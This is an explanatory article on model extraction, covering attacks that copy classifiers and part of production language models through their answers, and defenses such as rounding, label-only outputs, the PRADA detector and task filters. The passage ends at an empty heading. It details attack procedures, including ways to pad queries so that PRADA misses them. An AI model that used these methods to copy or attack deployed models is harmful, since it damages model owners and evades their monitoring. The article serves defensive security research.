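# Defenses against model extraction: rounding, PRADA and prediction poisoning

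## How a model is copied through its answers

Model extraction, which much of the literature calls model stealing, means copying a machine-learning model by using its answers to chosen queries, without access to its parameters, the internal numbers set during training. It is possible because companies sell access to a model's predictions. A customer sends an image or a record to a programming interface and typically pays for each prediction, while the model stays on the company's servers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run such platforms. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the platforms' basic design, because the interface must give strangers useful answers, and they can use those answers to copy the model.

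A model's owner pays for data, expert labeling and tuning, and someone who copies the model avoids most of these costs. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) spent about $30 on queries to a commercial service that analyzes facial characteristics, and trained a copy that performed 76% to 82% as well as the original.

### The extraction loop

Most of the models in this literature are classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. For each image, a classifier of handwritten digits computes a probability vector, a list of ten probabilities, one per digit, that add up to 1. For a badly written 7, the vector might put 0.80 on "7", 0.15 on "1" and the remaining 0.05 on the other eight digits. Some services return the whole vector, while others return a label-only answer, which here would be "7". The vector carries more information because it also shows that this 7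 looks somewhat like a 1.

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, set out the attack as a loop:

1. The attacker collects some unlabelled inputs.
2. The attacker sends them to the target model (the one that the owner serves) and stores each input with its answer. These pairs form the transfer set.
3. The attacker picks a network design and trains the copy on the transfer set.
4. The attacker chooses or makes further inputs, often with the help of the half-trained copy, and returns to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

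Training in step 3 means adjusting the copy's parameters until its probability vectors come close to the target's. The usual measure of the gap is the cross-entropy loss, −Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ, where yₖ is the probability that the target gave to class k and ŷₖ is the copy's probability for that class. For any answer y, the loss is lowest when the two vectors are equal. Engineers use nearly the same procedure, called knowledge distillation, to compress a large model of their own into a smaller one. They have the large model's training data and design, while the attacker usually has neither.

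Ignorance of the design turns out to matter little for imitation. When Orekondy and colleagues paired two common image networks, ResNet-34 and VGG-16, either could copy the other about as well as it could copy its own kind. Juuti and colleagues found one limit, in tests on digits: a copy with a simpler design than the target's imitated it badly, while an equal or richer design almost always served. (For very simple models, such as logistic regression, an attacker can go further and solve equations for the parameters themselves.)

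### What counts as a good copy

A rival who wants to offer the same service for less, or a customer who wants to stop paying for it, needs a copy with high test accuracy, which is the share of inputs held back from training that the copy classifies correctly. The owner loses revenue if either of them succeeds.

Agreement, which some papers call fidelity, is the share of test inputs on which the copy and the target give the same label, whether or not that label is correct. If the target mistakes a smudged 4 for a 9 and the copy does the same, the shared mistake raises agreement but not accuracy. Agreement matters to an attacker who wants to reproduce the target's behaviour, including its mistakes, which are harder to copy than its correct answers. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained a copy that matched 98.2% of its target's correct labels but only 51.4% of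 its wrong ones. They infer that better models are easier to copy faithfully because they make fewer mistakes for the copy to miss.

The remaining measure is the transfer rate, the share of adversarial examples prepared on the copy that also fool the target. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that a person still reads it correctly but a classifier does not. The standard illustration is a stop sign that a car's vision system takes for a yield sign. The efficient methods for finding such alterations require the model's gradients, which show how its output would respond to a small change in each pixel. The owner keeps the target's gradients private, but the attacker can compute the copy's gradients, use them to prepare adversarial examples, and then try those examples on the target. Researchers call an example non-targeted if any wrong class will do, and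 targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong class.

### Synthetic queries

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) aimed for transfer in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their attacker has no large collection of images and sees only labels. Sending every possible image is infeasible, and when they tried random noise, the copies failed to learn. So they used the copy itself to choose the next queries.

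The attacker starts with a few seed images, for instance ten of each digit, has the target label them and trains a first, poor copy. For each image x the attacker then computes the gradient of the copy's output for the label that the target assigned, and makes a new image

x′ = x + λ · sign(gradient).

Each pixel moves up or down by the same small step λ, depending on the sign of its gradient. This shifts the image in a direction in which the copy's output changes quickly, where more answers from the target are most informative. The attacker sends the new images to the target, adds them to the transfer set and retrains the copy. Each round doubles the set, so 100 seeds grow to 6,400 images in six rounds. Queries made this way are called synthetic queries, and the method is called Jacobian-based data augmentation, or JBDA (the Jacobian is the table of all these gradients).

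Papernot and colleagues tried this method on a digit classifier they had trained through MetaMind, a commercial hosting service that did not show them the model's design or parameters. The target was 94.97% accurate. With 150 seed images, the copy's accuracy rose from 24.86% to 81.20% after six rounds. The copy was still a poor digit reader, but 84.24% of the adversarial examples made on it also fooled the target. When the researchers instead used 100 seed digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the copy reached only 67.00% accuracy, yet 78.72% of its adversarial examples still fooled the target. An inaccurate copy can thus still be useful for attacking the target, so a defense that only keeps copies inaccurate may not prevent such attacks.

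Juuti and colleagues looked for better ways to make the synthetic images. They observed that successive images in the original method can start to overlap and add nothing new if the copy changes too little between rounds. Their main variant pushes each image towards a randomly chosen class in several small steps instead of one. Another ignores gradients and shifts the colours or brightness at random. They tested these variants on digits and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes, with ten seeds per class and somewhat more than 100,000 queries.

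| Attack | Digits: agreement | Digits: targeted transfer | Signs: agreement | Signs: targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 95.1% | 10.6% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Random-class variant | 97.9% | 39.3% | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Colour variant | – | – | 62.5% | 27.5% |

This comparison includes no digit results for the colour variant. In a separate test on digits, the variant scored 7 percentage points lower than the original image-generation method on agreement and 22 points lower on targeted transfer.

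Part of the gain comes from better training settings. Juuti and colleagues searched for these, and on digits the search alone raised agreement from 40.0% to 82.9%, before the attacker had sent any synthetic images. The trade-off between the attacker's goals is clearest on traffic signs, where the colour variant gave the best imitation but by far the worst targeted transfer.

### Natural queries

Knockoff Nets, the attack of Orekondy and colleagues, uses natural queries, which are ordinary images that may have nothing to do with the target's task. It needs no seeds or gradients. The attacker does not know the training data, the network's design or even what the classes stand for. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) points out that this is a weaker starting position than earlier attacks had assumed.

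In the main experiment, the attacker drew 60,000 photographs at random from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. One target sorted birds into 200 species, about 1% of which have a category in ImageNet. Most of the queries therefore had no right answer, but the target still returned probabilities over bird species. The copy trained on these photographs and answers identified 68.0% of real test birds, compared with 76.5% for the target. Another target graded diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale and had no overlap with ImageNet. Its copy reached 47.7%, compared with 58.1% for the target and 20% for guessing. Replacing ImageNet with another large photograph collection changed the results very little.

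Orekondy and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that learns from the answers which categories of photograph to draw on next. It raised the bird copy's accuracy modestly, to 69.7%. It sped up copying much more when the attacker's pool contained the target's own training images, needing only 10,000 queries to match a result that otherwise took 60,000.

A copy can learn about sparrows from pictures of furniture, perhaps partly because of what it shares with its target. Juuti and colleagues object that both networks in such experiments start out trained on ImageNet, so they have much in common before the first query, whereas their own targets and copies start untrained. The objection has some support in earlier experiments, cited by Oliynyk and colleagues, in which pretrained copies did worse against targets that had not been pretrained. It limits the finding but doesn't remove the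 threat, since pretrained networks are free to download and a copyist has every reason to use one.

The closer the attacker's images are to the target's task, the more accurate the copy. Oliynyk and colleagues used 45,000 queries, answered only with labels, to attack a classifier of everyday objects that was 97.1% accurate. Their copy reached 95.4% with the target's original training images, 91.4% with other photographs of the same kinds of object and 73.8% with pictures from an image generator. The attack with generated pictures used far fewer queries than earlier attacks of that kind, which needed millions where Knockoff Nets needs thousands, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023).

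Natural queries work better for an attacker who wants a working product. Queries made with gradients target the boundaries between classes, so the copies they produce are much less accurate, as *D-ADD* (2025) notes in its review of attacks. Knockoff Nets remains a standard test and is one of the two attacks in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

### The undefended baseline

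Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2020) give the fullest side-by-side comparison in *Prediction Poisoning*, where they measured how well attacks do against undefended targets as a baseline for testing a defense. They trained six targets on public image sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes), CUB200 (200 bird species) and Caltech256 (256 kinds of object). They ran four attacks on each target, with 50,000 queries per attack. Three of the attacks use gradients and started from 100 to 1,000 seeds. JBDA is the original gradient method, and JB-self and JB-top3 are variants from Juuti and colleagues. JB-self uses the gradient for the class that the copy predicts, and JB-top3 uses the gradients for the nearest classes. The fourth attack, Knockoff Nets, queried each target with pictures from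 a different set, such as handwritten letters for the digit classifier and ImageNet for the bird classifier. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Target | Target itself | JBDA | JB-self | JB-top3 | Knockoff Nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4 | 89.2 | 89.4 | 87.3 | 99.1 |
| FashionMNIST | 92.0 | 38.7 | 45.8 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR10 | 92.0 | 28.6 | 20.7 | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| CIFAR100 | 72.2 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 39.2 | 51.9 |
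| CUB200 | 80.4 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 21.5 | 65.1 |
| Caltech256 | 80.0 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 29.5 | 74.6 |

Every attack works on digits, but the gradient methods do worse as the number of classes grows. On birds, the best of them reaches only 21.5% accuracy, while Knockoff Nets keeps about four fifths of the target's accuracy. But the table measures only accuracy. Papernot and colleagues got their 84% transfer rate from a copy whose accuracy would be mediocre in this table, so synthetic queries can still do harm even when the copy's accuracy is low.

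The attacker in these tests has some advantages. The copy has the same design as the target, and the larger copies start from pretrained networks. The query budget is also large, since 50,000 queries equal the whole training set of CIFAR10 and are about twice that of Caltech256. The models are small image classifiers from 2019 and 2020, very different from the systems that companies now sell. Zhao and colleagues describe extraction research that has since spread to language models, image generators and the vision systems of self-driving cars.

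### The defender's problem

An owner cannot stop this simply by refusing to serve thieves, because a single query seldom identifies one. A photograph of a chair sent to a bird classifier may come from a thief or from a customer who clicked on the wrong file. *Prediction Poisoning* therefore assumes that the defender cannot tell a malicious query from an honest one and does not know which attack to expect, so customers and thieves receive the same answers. A defense has to rely on some difference in what they send or in what they do with the answers. Synthetic queries differ from a customer's because the attacker makes them from one another in steps of a chosen size, but natural queries differ much less. Customers and thieves both read the answers, but thieves also train a model on them.

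Rounding the probabilities, or returning only the label, removes detail that a copy could learn from but many customers never use. PRADA, the detector that Juuti and colleagues built, measures the distances between one customer's queries and raises an alarm when their distribution strays too far from a bell curve. Prediction poisoning alters the probabilities, within a fixed limit, so that a copy trained on them learns in the wrong direction.

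## Giving less precise answers: rounding and labels only

Rounding the probabilities and returning only the label are both easy to add to an existing service, and neither changes the class the target model predicts. How much they protect the model depends on what an attacker could learn from the digits they remove. For the simplest models, an attacker who has those digits can recover every parameter.

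### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression sorts inputs into two classes. It multiplies each of the d numbers that describe an input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and turns the sum into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)). Here x is the input, w the list of weights and b the bias. Anyone who sees p can undo the last step:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b.

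Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown parameters. There are d weights and one bias, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them all if the equations are independent.

Take a model with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. For the query (0, 0), both weights drop out of the equation. The answer is 0.6225, so b = ln(0.6225/0.3775) = 0.5. The query (1, 0) returns 0.9241, which means that the first weight plus the bias is 2.5, so the weight is 2. The query (0, 1) returns 0.3775, and the same calculation gives −1 for the second weight. Rounding the three answers has this effect:

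| Precision | Answers | Recovered weights | Recovered bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four decimals | 0.6225, 0.9241, 0.3775 | (2.00, −1.00) | 0.50 |
| Two decimals | 0.62, 0.92, 0.38 | (1.95, −0.98) | 0.49 |
| One decimal | 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 | (1.79, −0.81) | 0.41 |
| Labels only | yes, yes, no | no unique solution | – |

Rounding changes the copied parameters, but it moves the line that separates the two classes much less. The target's line is x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5. A copy made from two-decimal answers has the line x₂ = 1.99x₁ + 0.5, and one made from one-decimal answers has x₂ = 2.21x₁ + 0.5. An attacker can also send more than three queries and fit the parameters to all the answers, which averages out much of the rounding error. If the target returns only labels, the three answers contain only three bits of information, and infinitely many models would produce them.

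In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied logistic regression models that they had trained on public data, using 41 queries on average. The copies agreed with their targets on every input tested. At Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per 1,000 queries, each copy cost less than 10 cents. The number of queries depends on the number of features in an input, not the amount of training data, so an expensive model can be as cheap to copy as any other. On Amazon's service, the researchers copied their own digit classifier in 70 seconds with 650 queries.

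The method also works on softmax regression, which handles more than two classes. Each answer gives one equation per class, but the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker solves them by numerical optimization. This amounts to training a copy on the target's probabilities. A softmax model with 530 parameters took 530 queries to match perfectly. For a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries gave 99.96% agreement.

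### How much rounding helps

Among the services that Tramèr and colleagues examined, BigML returned five decimal places and Amazon sixteen significant digits. The researchers repeated their attacks with rounded answers. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on attacks against softmax models. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone.

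Rounding protected some decision trees much better. A decision tree takes an input through a series of questions to an endpoint, or leaf, and every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same label and confidence score. The attacker uses that score to recognize the leaf. They change one feature of the input at a time, and a new score shows that the input has reached a different leaf. If rounding gives two leaves the same score, the attacker can miss the question that separates them. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees tested, but two trees stayed fully exposed until the researchers rounded to two decimals. Rounding did not protect trees that predict a quantity, such as a price, because the predicted quantity itself identifies the leaf.

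Rounding can defeat an attack that needs exact values to tell things apart. It does little against an attack that fits a model to many values at once, as most attacks on neural networks do, because a copy trained on 0.80 instead of 0.803 learns almost the same thing.

### Labels alone against small models

Withholding the probabilities makes equation solving impossible, but an attacker can still search for the decision boundary, the surface where the target's label changes. An older attack by Lowd and Meek does this for linear classifiers. It takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them until it has a point almost exactly on the boundary. Enough of these points determine the boundary. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, this took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving.

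Adaptive retraining reduces the number of queries needed to copy a model that returns only labels. The attacker trains a rough copy, queries the target on the inputs where the copy is least certain, and trains again. With 827 queries on average, the copy matched the target on more than 99% of inputs. Softmax models took 26,000 queries on average, about 100 times as many as equation solving. At Google's price, those 26,000 queries cost $13. For models this small, returning only labels multiplies the cost of an attack, but the cost remains low.

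Small neural networks were harder to extract. The researchers used 108,200 queries per network to reach 99.16% agreement, and choosing the queries cleverly was little better than choosing them at random. They were unsure whether extraction would still save an attacker money over paying for predictions.

### Deep networks and the number of classes

Deep image classifiers have far too many parameters for these methods, so attackers train a copy on whatever the target returns. Orekondy and colleagues measured how much accuracy the copy loses when the target returns only labels, using Knockoff Nets, the attack that queries with unrelated photographs. The copy lost only 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR10, which has 10 classes, but 23.4 points on CUB200, which has 200 bird species, the largest drop among their targets. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* reports the same pattern. With labels only,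 the copy's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.6% for traffic signs in 43 classes and from 54.8% to 18.0% for the 200 bird species.

One reason is that a label carries little of the information in the full vector when there are many classes. A label that picks one of 10 classes carries at most 3.3 bits, and one that picks from 200 carries at most 7.6, while the full vector grows from 10 probabilities to 200. The copy also has more pairs of classes that it might confuse, 19,900 with 200 classes compared with 45 with 10. If an attacker spreads 50,000 queries evenly, each of 10 classes gets 5,000 examples, but each of 200 gets only 250. In practice the spread is uneven. If the attacker sends photographs of furniture to a bird classifier, for example, it won't assign them equally to all species, and some species may hardly appear in the transfer set. A probability vector partly makes up for this,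 since every answer includes a value for every species.

The number of classes is probably not the whole explanation, since bird species also look more alike than aeroplanes and frogs do. Neither comparison separates the effect of this similarity from the effect of the number of classes.

The two bird results differ partly because the attacks started from different levels. With full probabilities, the copy in the label comparison of *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* reached 54.8%. The same paper's reproduction of the original attack reached 70.9%, and Orekondy and colleagues' copy reached 65.1%. The loss from hiding probabilities evidently depends on the attacker's queries and training as well as on the interface, so an owner cannot count on a loss of either 23 or 37 points.

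An attacker with suitable images can copy a model well from labels alone, as Oliynyk and colleagues did. Label-only answers are therefore weakest against a well-prepared rival, who also has the most to gain. They don't prevent adversarial examples either, since Papernot and colleagues made theirs without probabilities. But Juuti and colleagues found that probabilities make adversarial examples transfer more often, while hardly changing how often the copy agrees with the original. An owner who fears evasion more than imitation therefore has another reason to hide the probabilities.

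### Exact parameters from labels

All these label-only copies of neural networks are approximations. Cryptographers have asked whether an attacker could use labels to recover a network's actual parameters, much as one might work out a cipher's secret key from its output. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) showed that this is possible for one family of networks.

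The family uses ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between these two states, the network behaves like a linear function and its decision boundary is flat. The boundary usually bends where a neuron switches. An attacker who sees only labels can still find the boundary, follow a flat piece of it and notice where it changes direction.

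Each bend lies on the surface where one neuron switches. The attacker collects many bends and groups those that belong to the same neuron. Together they determine the tilt of that neuron's switching surface, which gives the neuron's weights up to a scale factor and a sign. The scale doesn't matter, because the next layer can compensate for it. The sign determines which side of the surface the neuron is active on. To find it, Carlini and colleagues walk along the boundary in both directions and compare how soon a neuron in a later layer switches, which tends to happen earlier on the active side. They repeat the comparison at hundreds of bends and take a majority vote. Once they know the whole layer, they can calculate its effect and move on to the next.

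They applied the method to a CIFAR10 classifier with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. The best earlier label-only attack had handled at most four hidden neurons. The new attack's running time grows polynomially with the number of neurons (as a fixed power of it), while the earlier attack's grew exponentially.

However, the demonstration was not a complete attack from the outside. For each layer, the researchers assumed they had already recovered the earlier layers perfectly. They also calculated gradients from the network itself instead of measuring them through queries, and they left out the time for grouping the bends, which they expected to take weeks. The target had nearly a million parameters but classified only 52% of test images correctly.

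A more basic objection came from Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* A neuron that never switches produces no bend. In trained networks with 20 layers, they found neurons that were almost always active, and the chance of seeing the rarest switches fell exponentially with depth. An attacker who waits for such a switch may need exponentially many queries. Skipping the neuron doesn't work either, because its output feeds into the next layer and causes an error there that further bends cannot remove. (A neuron that is always inactive does no harm, since it contributes nothing.)

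Ito and colleagues also proposed a way around the problem. A neuron that is always active never cuts anything off, so it acts as a linear step, and the attacker can recover its weights combined with those of the next layer. The resulting copy is correct as long as the neuron stays active. The attack then works in principle, but the researchers describe both versions as theoretical because small numerical errors build up from layer to layer.

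Work in 2026 has made label-only extraction more practical. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a faster way to group bends, which estimates the direction of a neuron's weights from each single bend and then compares the directions. Grouping 2,000 bends took about a minute, compared with 847 hours for the original method. The researchers also extended label-only extraction to convolutional networks with max pooling, a common design for images in which a layer applies the same small filter across the whole picture and keeps only the strongest responses. They recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, an early digit reader, in under 13 hours with about 2 billion queries.

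The first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks of this family followed in September, in Ito, Miura and Todo's *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). The attack works out the signs from bends already collected, with no further queries. They used it to copy digit and clothing classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with their targets on 98.5% to 100% of inputs, but these inputs were random noise, not pictures.

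The attack needed about 5 billion queries for a network with four hidden layers and more than 100 billion for one with six. The smaller network has only about 13,500 parameters, yet copying it at Google's 2016 price would cost more than $2.5 million. Knockoff Nets makes a useful copy of a much larger network with 50,000 queries. Exact extraction shows that returning only labels doesn't keep parameters secret in principle, but at these prices it isn't a practical way to steal a product.

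The attacks also depend on conditions that a commercial service may not meet. They apply only to ReLU networks that are fully connected or have fairly simple convolutional layers. The attacker must send arbitrary inputs with very fine differences between them, but an ordinary image file allows only 256 levels per colour. Most of the attacks also assume that the attacker knows the network's design. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption for convolutional networks in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*. A convolutional filter covers only a small patch of the image, so the recovered weights are zero everywhere else, and the pattern of zeros reveals the size and spacing of the filters. Their method recovered the design of every network they tested, with only a few additional queries.

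### Token probabilities in language models

A language model is also a kind of classifier. At each step it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and the next token is chosen from that list. Some providers have let customers see the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used such an interface to recover the last layer of commercial models. That layer turns a hidden list of perhaps a few thousand numbers into scores for a much larger vocabulary. The scores therefore contain only as many independent directions as the list has numbers, no matter how many answers an attacker collects. Counting the directions gives the list's length, and the directions themselves give the layer's weights, up to a linear transformation that the attacker cannot determine.

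OpenAI's interface showed only a few probabilities at a time, but it let customers raise the score of any token. The researchers pieced together the full list of scores by raising one token after another into view. For less than $20, they extracted the last layer, but no other part, of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They estimated that extracting the same layer of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000.

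OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. Hiding the probabilities alone would not have been enough, because the researchers also had a slower version that needed only the top token and the ability to adjust scores. Hiding them also does not prevent ordinary imitation, because every token of generated text is a label that a rival can train on.

### What honest users lose

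Tramèr and colleagues point out that an interface that returns less detail must still be useful to honest customers. Some customers never look at the probabilities. For example, an app that names the bird in a photograph can work with labels alone, although "probably a song sparrow" is a better answer than a wrong name stated with certainty.

Some customers need a model's probabilities to decide when to act. A clinic might accept a model's reading of an eye scan above 95% confidence and send the rest to a doctor. If the model returns only a label such as "healthy", the clinic has to trust every answer equally or check them all. The right threshold depends on the customer's costs. If missing a fraud costs nine times as much as investigating an innocent payment, it pays to investigate whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 10%. A two-class model that returns only the more likely label in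 effect sets the threshold at 50% for every customer.

Less precise answers also make it harder to rank cases. A team that can inspect 100 payments a day wants the 100 most suspicious, but labels alone don't show which of the flagged payments those are. Rounding creates ties too, especially near 0 and 1, where many confident predictions fall. Customers who receive only labels also can't check calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches actual results. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. A customer who receives confidence scores can test this on cases with known outcomes and correct for an overconfident model.

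Rounding to two decimal places would preserve most of these uses, but it left the softmax models in the 2016 tests much easier to copy than returning only labels did. Coarser answers give more protection but remove some information that honest customers use.

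## PRADA: detecting extraction from the pattern of queries

If an owner can detect extraction, honest customers can keep receiving full, exact probabilities. Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA (Protecting Against DNN Model Stealing Attacks) to detect extraction by comparing each customer's queries with one another. The owner needs only a way to measure the distance between two inputs and a threshold for raising the alarm.

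### The algorithm

PRADA relies on the fact that the distances between pairs of random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, nearly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. An image is a point in such a space because each pixel has a minimum and a maximum value. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an honest customer's images to follow a similar curve, and those between an attacker's images to depart from it.

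For images they used Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. PRADA keeps a separate record for each customer and handles every query in the same way:

1. The target model classifies the query.
2. PRADA finds the nearest stored query with the same predicted class and adds the distance to a list, D. (It simply stores the first query of each class, which has nothing to compare with.)
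3. If this distance is above the threshold for the class, PRADA stores the new query too. The stored queries are called the growing set.
4. Each time the set grows, PRADA recalculates the threshold as the mean minus one standard deviation of the distances recorded for the stored queries. The threshold can rise but never fall.
5. Once D contains more than 100 distances, PRADA leaves out any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean and measures how closely the rest fit a bell curve. It raises an alarm if the fit is below a chosen value, δ.

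Suppose a customer's first "7" enters the growing set with a recorded distance of 0. The second is 9 away from it, and the third is 8 away from the nearer of the two. The recorded distances 0, 9 and 8 have a mean of 5.7 and a standard deviation of 4.0, so the threshold is about 1.6. If the customer then sends a near-duplicate at distance 1, PRADA adds the 1 to D, where it still counts as evidence, but does not store the image, which keeps the growing set small.

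The measure of fit is the Shapiro-Wilk statistic:

W = (Σᵢ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)².

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ come from the expected values of a sorted sample from a bell curve. W is roughly the squared correlation between the sorted distances and those expected values. It is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve and lower when they do not.

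Synthetic queries stand out because the attacker makes them in steps of a fixed size. The original gradient method, JBDA, moves every pixel up or down by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A digit image has 784 pixels, so whatever it shows, the new image is √(784 × 0.1²) = 0.1 × 28 = 2.8 away from its parent if no pixel is cut off at black or white. As long as the parent is the nearest stored image of the same class, PRADA records 2.8 repeatedly, and D has a spike that a bell curve would not have.

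### What the tests found

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on their digit and traffic-sign classifiers with four attacks. They used the existing JBDA attack, their own random-class and colour variants of it, and an earlier line-search attack by Tramèr and colleagues. The line-search attack starts with random images and then searches for inputs near the copy's decision boundary.

They also simulated 30 honest customers, who each sent 6,000 images. These were digits or signs from the target's image collection, similar pictures from another collection, or random noise. The researchers divided each customer's queries into batches of 50 and counted each batch that set off at least one alarm as a false positive. The table gives the number of queries each attacker sent before PRADA raised the alarm.

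| Target and δ | False positive rate | Line search | JBDA | Random-class variant | Colour variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.95 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | – |
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | – |
| Signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, one scenario left out | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched to synthetic images. On digits, the first 100 queries were natural seed images. If all ten digits have appeared, PRADA cannot test the distances before query 111, so it caught JBDA almost as early as it could. By then the attacker may already have a useful copy, since well-tuned training on the seeds alone gave 82.9% agreement. The line-search attack ran much longer before PRADA detected it, but it also copies a neural network slowly.

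PRADA missed the random-class variant on traffic signs at lower settings of δ because the variant takes larger steps, and the resulting distances happened to resemble those between real photographs of signs. PRADA detected it only at δ = 0.94, and the false positive rate for that setting excludes one kind of legitimate use, in which a car photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. Photographs of the same sign are close together and those of different signs are far apart, so the distances do not form a bell curve. These legitimate sequences cause many false alarms at δ = 0.94.

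In their abstract, Juuti and colleagues write that PRADA detects "all prior model extraction attacks with no false positives". The claim is true of the two earlier attacks they tested, at suitable settings. It does not cover their own random-class variant, and they did not test Knockoff Nets, the natural-query attack. They concede in the body of the paper that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

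### False alarms in a large service

At a false positive rate of 0.1% per batch of 50 queries, a service that handles a million batches a day would get about 1,000 false alarms. If attackers sent 100 of those batches and the detector caught every one, only about one alarm in eleven would be real. An honest customer who sent 6,000 queries, or 120 batches, would have an 11% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent.

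PRADA raised no false alarms in 1,800 honest batches of queries on digits. If those batches were independent, that result would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true false-alarm rate of about 1 in 600.

The owner also has to decide how to respond to an alarm. Juuti and colleagues suggest blocking the customer or returning wrong labels from then on, and either would be a serious penalty for an honest customer. They recommend setting δ during a period when only honest customers use the service, at the highest value that causes no false alarms. An honest customer who later uses the service in a new way may still set off a false alarm.

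### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows how PRADA works could add dummy queries that make the distances look normal but do not help train the copy. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take 3 to 10 dummy queries for every useful one. JBDA on digits would need 14,274 dummy queries on top of 1,600 useful ones. Juuti and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they chose suitable distances without making images that produce them. When they tried to make such images, none of their four methods fooled the detector.

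The extra queries matter less when predictions are cheap. At Google's 2016 price, the padded digit attack would cost about $8, and the most expensive case in the estimate, with about 110,000 queries, would cost $55. Juuti and colleagues left it to future work to defend against attackers who imitate honest distributions.

### Natural queries

Knockoff Nets sends ordinary, unaltered photographs, so PRADA has no fixed step to find. In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) tested PRADA on CIFAR10. After 500 queries, it caught 94% to 97% of the gradient-based attacks but only 2% to 4% of the attacks with natural queries. After 100 queries, it caught none of either kind.

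*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar gap but many more false positives. In most of its CIFAR10 comparisons, PRADA flagged 36% of honest batches of 500 queries but only 28% of Knockoff Nets batches. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues had measured a false positive rate of only 0.05% with almost the same δ. Both teams were promoting their own detectors, but the difference shows that the false positive rate depends strongly on the model and on the researchers' choice of honest traffic.

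A different approach is to check whether a query belongs to the target's task at all. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* describes a filter that does this for each image separately. The researchers trained it to distinguish the target's own training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. They used a pretrained network and retrained only its last layer, which takes minutes on an ordinary processor. They then tested it with images it had not seen:

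| Target | Attack images caught | Honest images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 93% | 93% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 99% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR10 | 96% | 96% |
| Caltech256 | 63% | 56% |

The filter failed on Caltech256 because that collection covers many of the same everyday objects as ImageNet. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues object that the filter learned from the same source as the attacker's images, which a real defender could not count on. But the results hardly changed when the attacker's photographs came from another collection, OpenImages. This partly answers the objection, although both collections contain general web photographs.

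Because the filter checks each image separately, an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over several accounts. But an owner who refused every flagged image would reject 7% of honest customers' bird photographs. Counting flags per customer would be fairer, since about 7 in 100 of an honest customer's images would be flagged, compared with about 93 in 100 of a Knockoff Nets attacker's, but the defense would then depend on accounts again.

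The filter does not work when the attacker has images like the target's own. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that the same limitation applies to every method that looks for out-of-place queries. Search engines and data vendors often have suitable images. Oliynyk and colleagues found that these images also produce the best copies, so such filters work best against attackers with less suitable data.

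### Later detectors

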